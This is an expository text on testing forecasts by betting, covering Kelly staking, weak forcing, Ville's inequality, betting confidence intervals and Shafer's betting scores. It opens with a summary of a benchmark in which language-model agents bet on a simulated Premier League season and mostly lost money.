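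Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents rather than a fixed formula in *KellyBench*. They gave five language models a bankroll and years of football data, and had them bet on a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agents could write and run their own prediction programs and were scored on the change in log capital. Each model played the season five times. All five lost money on average, from 8 per cent of the bankroll for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. These were leading models in the spring of 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

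Most of the agents first tested their methods on past seasons and often found a profit, but it did not continue in the new season. The main cause was that, on the bets they placed, the agents' probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the odds. Kelly's formula turns such an error into a steady loss, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5 per cent increased that loss.

Poor staking added to the losses. In seven runs the agent wrote a program to calculate the Kelly bet but never used it, and one run of Kimi K2.5 ended with the agent accidentally betting 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match. Six runs lost everything, which the benchmark scores as minus infinity. Runs in which the agent kept updating its model during the season lost 11 per cent on average, compared with 70 per cent for those in which it never did, though the stronger language models also updated more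 often. In one run, GPT-5.4 cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season after its results showed no edge over the market.

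## What a large capital shows about the forecast

So far the investor has bet to increase his capital. He can also place the same bets with play money to test whether a forecaster's prices are right. If they are, no betting rule should make him rich, so a large capital is evidence against them. Game-theoretic probability uses this idea to prove theorems about infinite play, and statisticians use it to build tests that work on a finite record.

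### Weak forcing

In this theory, an event is any set of infinite sequences of moves, such as the set of all sequences whose average tends to 0. A betting strategy weakly forces an event if it never risks debt and its capital is unbounded on every sequence outside the event.

The name is a little misleading, because the strategy does not compel the market to do anything. The market can make the event fail, but the investor's capital then becomes unbounded. The rules of Miyabe and Takemura's game require the market to keep the investor's capital from tending to infinity.

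Weakly forcing an event requires capital to be unbounded on every sequence outside the event, while forcing it requires capital to tend to infinity there. The second condition is stronger, since capital that keeps reaching new highs but falls back to 0.01 after each one is unbounded and does not tend to infinity. An investor can turn any weakly forcing strategy into a forcing one by splitting the starting capital into accounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Account $k$ follows the strategy with its own money and stops betting once it has multiplied that money by $2^k$, at which point it holds at least 1. On a sequence outside the event, every account eventually stops, so the total tends to infinity. Most papers therefore treat the two notions as equivalent.

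No finite record can violate a law of this kind, because the running average may be 0.9 after a million moves and still tend to 0 later.

The definition contains no probabilities, but it also applies to random processes. If each move has mean 0 given the past, the capital of any strategy that avoids debt converges to a finite limit with probability one, so the sequences outside a weakly forced event have total probability zero. Kumon and colleagues use this step to turn their betting theorem into an ordinary theorem about random sums. Kumon and Takemura prefer the betting version in one respect, because conventional proofs often ignore the exceptions of probability zero, while a betting proof gives one explicit strategy whose capital becomes unboundedly large on all of them.

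### What each rule forces

The lower bound on capital under the past-average rule implies that the rule weakly forces the average move to shrink at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, which keeps the sum $s_N$ within about $\sqrt{N\log N}$. Kazuoki Azuma proved the corresponding result for random processes in 1967, with a limit $\sqrt2$ times as large. Kumon and Takemura consider the two results virtually the same, and value theirs for its short proof.

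This limit depends on the number of rounds but not on the size of the moves. Suppose the move in round $k$ is always $1/\sqrt k$ or $-1/\sqrt k$. After a million rounds the limit is about 3,700, but the sum could not exceed 2,000 even if every move were positive, so the law rules out no sequence of moves.

Kumon and colleagues prove that SOS does better, weakly forcing $s_N$ to stay within some constant multiple of $\sqrt{V_N\log V_N}$, however fast or slowly the squared variation $V_N$ grows. If $V_N$ stays bounded, so must $s_N$. For a single item whose $V_N$ grows without limit, they show that the constant is 1. The full-range Robbins mixture of Agrawal and Ramdas tightens the bound to $\sqrt{2V_N\log\log V_N}$, again when $V_N$ grows without limit.

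| Rule | Eventual limit on the size of the sum | Moves of ±1, 1,000 rounds | Moves of ±1, a million rounds | Moves of ±1/√k, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | $\sqrt{N\log N}$ | 83 | 3,717 | 3,717 |
| SOS | $\sqrt{V_N\log V_N}$ | 83 | 3,717 | 6.2 |
| Full-range Robbins mixture | $\sqrt{2V_N\log\log V_N}$ | 62 | 2,292 | 5.3 |

The last limit is the upper half of the law of the iterated logarithm. The lower half is that the sum of a fair random game keeps returning to that limit, so no tighter limit holds. Agrawal and Ramdas do not try to force the lower half. Miyabe and Takemura (2012), in *The Law of the Iterated Logarithm in Game-Theoretic Probability*, force both halves in a game with unlimited moves, under conditions on the forecaster's prices. Their investor can also bet on the square of each move and on a function that grows slightly faster than the square.

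### How low regret becomes a law

All three limits follow the same pattern. Suppose the investor's capital never exceeds some number $B$. By the definition of regret, the hindsight log capital is then at most $\log B+R_N$, where $R_N$ is his regret. But the hindsight log capital cannot be small if the sum is large. The lower bound from the cautious shortcut, slightly simplified, gives

$$\frac{s_N^2}{2V_N+\tfrac43|s_N|}\;\le\;\log B+R_N.$$

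Neither $V_N$ nor $|s_N|$ can exceed $N$, so the left side is at least $0.3\,N\bar x_N^2$. If the regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average $\bar x_N$ must therefore tend to 0. Every rule with such regret weakly forces the law of large numbers.

The regret determines the rate. When $V_N$ grows without limit and the regret grows more slowly than $V_N$, the sum becomes small compared with $V_N$, and the inequality reduces to roughly $s_N^2\le2V_NR_N$. A regret of $\tfrac12\log V_N$, which is usual for SOS, gives a bound of $\sqrt{V_N\log V_N}$. A regret of $\log\log V_N$ gives the iterated-logarithm limit.

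### Ville's inequality

A finite record needs a different argument, and probability has to come back in. Call a forecast right if it equals the mean of the next outcome given everything that came before. Every allowed bet then multiplies capital by a factor whose expected value is 1. Ville's inequality, from the 1939 book, states that for a right forecast

$$P(\text{capital ever reaches } 1/a)\le a.$$

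Suppose the investor starts with a capital of 1 and stops betting as soon as it reaches 20. If the forecast is correct, his expected capital after any number of rounds is still 1. His capital is never negative, and it is at least 20 if he has stopped, so the probability that he has stopped is at most 1/20. We can therefore reject the forecast at the 5 per cent level if his capital reaches 20, and at the 1 per cent level if it reaches 100.

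The investor may check his capital after every round and stop when he likes, but a conventional test does not allow this. For coin tosses scored +1 and −1, the test rejects fairness at the 5 per cent level if the sum of $N$ tosses exceeds about $1.96\sqrt N$ in absolute value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum for a fair coin eventually exceeds this bound with probability one, so a tester who checks after every toss and continues long enough will reject a fair coin.

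Betting is a general way to test a claimed mean. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* proves that the outcomes have the claimed mean given the past if and only if every allowed betting rule is a fair game. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (Arnold and Clerico, 2026) builds on a related result for a single outcome. For any nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution with mean $m$, there is a bet whose payoff, $1+\alpha(y-m)$, is at least as large as the score for every outcome $y$.

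### Sixty heads in a hundred

Suppose somebody claims that a coin is fair, and it lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. An investor who uses the flat-prior rule ends with

$$K_{100}=\frac{2^{100}\,60!\,40!}{101!}\approx0.91,$$

so he has lost money. The best constant ratio in hindsight, 0.2, would have produced 7.5.

The capital of 7.5 is not evidence, because choosing the betting ratio in hindsight makes money on average even in a fair game. Over 100 tosses of a fair coin the hindsight capital averages 13.2, so Shtar'kov's strategy would have ended with $7.5/13.2\approx0.57$. An investor who had announced a ratio of 0.2 before the first toss could honestly report 7.5, though this is still well short of 20.

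| Heads | Hindsight capital | Flat-prior capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| 66 of 100 | 183 | 22 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 560 million | 22 million |

In a conventional one-sided test, 60 heads in 100 tosses has a p-value of 0.028, which is the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least that often. This assumes that the tester fixed the number of tosses and the side to look at beforehand. The flat-prior investor fixed neither, and he needs 66 heads in 100 for his capital to pass 20. If the coin keeps landing heads 60 per cent of the time, his capital passes 20 after about 280 tosses. Someone who knew the bias would need about 149.

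### Intervals made of surviving forecasts

A tester often wants to know which forecasts are still believable, as well as whether one forecast is wrong. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run a separate game against every candidate mean $m$ between 0 and 1, each with a starting capital of 1. At any time, the 95 per cent confidence set contains the candidates against which capital has stayed below 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that capital in the game against the true mean ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, so the probability that the set contains the true mean at every time is at least 95 per cent.

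For the coin, the flat-prior investor's capital against each candidate is again a ratio of two probabilities, so calculating it doesn't require replaying the bets. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the candidates from about 0.44 to 0.75 remain. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval is about 0.545 to 0.654. The conventional interval for that many tosses, 0.570 to 0.630, is a little over half as wide, but it is valid only if the tester decided in advance to stop at 1,000.

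Agrawal and Ramdas relate the width to regret. The game against $m$ excludes it once the hindsight log capital exceeds $\log(1/a)$ plus the regret, so the width is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/a)+R_n}{n}}.$$

For outcomes between 0 and 1 that vary little, betting gives much narrower intervals than Hoeffding's classical formula, which assumes the largest possible variance. For 1,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.07, Hoeffding's 95 per cent interval extends 0.043 on either side of the average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build a simpler interval from the same kind of process as the betting interval. It extends only about 0.006 by their large-sample formula, and in their simulations the betting intervals are narrower still. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's theory does not account for so large an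 improvement, and studies how narrow any valid interval can be.

The surviving candidates may not form an interval, because the investor can bet differently in each candidate's game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid gaps by using the same underlying bets for every candidate, capped only where the allowed range requires it. They also keep two accounts, one for bets on high outcomes and one for bets on low outcomes, and count only the larger balance as the capital.

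### Shafer's case for betting scores

Glenn Shafer wants scientists to report the results of bets instead of p-values. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), he defines a bet's betting score as the factor by which it multiplies the money at risk. He suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Readers often mistake a small p-value for near-certainty, but they know that a bettor can be lucky.

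Betting also suits the way research proceeds. When one team gets a promising result, a second team can stake the first team's capital on a new experiment, and the two scores multiply even if nobody planned the sequence. Shafer gives the example of a scientist who tries 20 chemicals and finds an effect only with the last, at the 5 per cent level. If she staked a dollar on each as an all-or-nothing bet, she put in 20 dollars and got 20 back, a score of 1. If the earlier trials had been mildly encouraging and she had bet less drastically, she might instead have had twenty scores of 1.1, which multiply to 6.7.

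Shafer treats the belief that makes a bet the Kelly bet as the alternative hypothesis. From it he calculates what he calls the implied target, the score a scientist can reasonably hope for if the alternative is true. The target is $e$ raised to the expected log score under the alternative. For a betting ratio of 0.2 over 100 even-money tosses it is 7.5, so the scientist can tell before the first toss that 100 tosses are too few for a score of 20 to be a reasonable hope.

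"Testing by Betting" gives two examples in which the p-value and the result of the bet lead to different conclusions. In the first, a hypothesis predicts a normally distributed result with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the alternative has mean 1 and the same standard deviation, and the result is 30. The p-value is 0.001, which looks decisive, but the bet on the alternative multiplies the bettor's money by only 1.34. Its target, the growth to hope for if the alternative is true, was only 1.005, so the study could hardly have distinguished the two hypotheses. In the second example, the alternative has mean 37 and the result is 16.5. The p-value is just under 0.05, but the bettor loses more than half his money because 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37.

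Because scientists will go on quoting p-values, Shafer proposes converting a p-value $p$ into the score $1/\sqrt p-1$, which turns 0.05 into 3.5 and 0.001 into 31. The reciprocal $1/p$ would not be a fair score, since only someone who knew the result in advance could have placed the bet that earns it. The same correction applies to an investor who quotes the highest capital he ever held. The reciprocal of that peak is a p-value, so a peak of 20 converts to a score of about 3.5. If he had named 20 as his threshold beforehand, reaching it would refute the forecast at the 5 per cent level, whatever happened afterwards.

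Shafer admits that his choice of formula is arbitrary. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, calls it "most unnatural" and prefers the negative logarithm of the p-value, which also has an expected value of 1 under the hypothesis. The two formulas give similar results for a p-value of 0.05 (3.5 and 3.0) but not for 0.001 (31 and 6.9). Greenland also asks for real examples in which the study's aims justify the choice of bet and the assumptions about sampling are uncertain. Those assumptions matter for any test by betting, because Ville's inequality applies only if the game matches the way the data arose.

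### Log-optimal tests

A capital that grows at the best possible rate $g$ reaches $1/a$ after about $\log(1/a)/g$ rounds, which is asymptotically the fastest a test at level $a$ can reject. In *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove the converse by building a capital that grows at the rate $g$ from a family of tests that reject at this speed, one for each level in a list.

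A test with level $a$ works as an all-or-nothing bet that pays $1/a$ times the stake if the test ever rejects. The investor divides his capital among the tests, and his winnings are the sum of the payoffs. Suppose the levels are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If he stakes the same fractions of his capital, every successful test pays exactly 1. His winnings then equal the number of tests that have rejected, which increases only in proportion to time, so the growth rate is 0. If the share on test $k$ is instead proportional to $1/k^2$, the payoffs nearly double from one test to the next and the growth rate is $g$. The proof needs rejection times that settle at the optimal speed on almost every sequence, so tests that are fast only on average are not enough.

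*Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) considers a tester who can observe only one of several data sources per round, such as a drug company testing whether any of several doses works. Ville's inequality still holds when the tester chooses each source based on past results. The paper's algorithm balances trying each source against returning to the most informative one, and its capital grows as fast in the long run as if the tester had known from the start which source was best.

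The best bet is less obvious when the alternative is vague. Arnold and Clerico look for the bet with the highest expected log score in the worst case. For outcomes between 0 and 1, if the claimed mean is $m$ and the alternative is a mean of $\mu$, this is the Kelly bet on a ticket, with $\mu$ as the investor's probability. If the alternative is only that the mean differs from $m$, the best worst-case choice is to bet nothing, because a bet on either side of $m$ loses if the true mean is on the other side. They get a more useful answer by comparing each bet with the best one for the true distribution, as in regret. The optimal single bet is then the Kelly bet of someone who believes the mean is one half, which is also the flat-prior investor's first bet.

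### What a low capital leaves open

Capital below 20 does not show that a forecast is right. The investor who saw 60 heads in 100 tosses lost money although the coin may well have been biased, because he lost more while learning the ratio than he had yet gained from his edge. Shafer concludes that a low score suggests the hypothesis did better than the bettor's alternative, and that the tester should try a rather different bet next time.

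An investor can also miss an error because his rule never bets on it. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.4 on days when the chance of rain is really 0.6, and 0.6 on days when it is really 0.4, with equally many days of each kind. The moves average 0 overall, so an investor who looks for a single best ratio finds no edge, however long he plays. If he keeps separate records for the two forecasts, with a flat prior for each, he multiplies his capital by about 98 over 100 typical days.

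Kumon, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Logistic Betting Strategy against Probability Forecasting*, chose a strategy that could find such errors. They bet against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain probabilities with a model that adjusts the forecaster's log odds using other information available before the bet, and spread their capital over many possible adjustments. Their strategy beat the agency by exploiting its tendency to avoid clear-cut forecasts. An investor can bet on that tendency by, for example, multiplying the log odds by 1.5, which turns a forecast of 0.8 into 0.89 and one of 0.2 into 0.11. If this bet makes money, it shows that the forecasts are too close to 0.5.

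A large capital counts as evidence only against the prices at which the investor bet. A profit in the Tokyo share game, for example, would not be a criticism of the stock market, because the investor bet only on a change in the average return. If the investor used information that the forecaster lacked, a profit shows that the information was useful, but the forecaster may have done as well as anyone could without it.

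Selection alone can produce a large capital even when the forecast is right. If 1,000 people test a right forecast independently, up to 50 of them can be expected to raise their capital from 1 to 20 at some point. The same applies to one person who tries many strategies and reports the best. The average of the strategies' capitals is still a fair score, as it was for the neural networks that bet on Sony shares.
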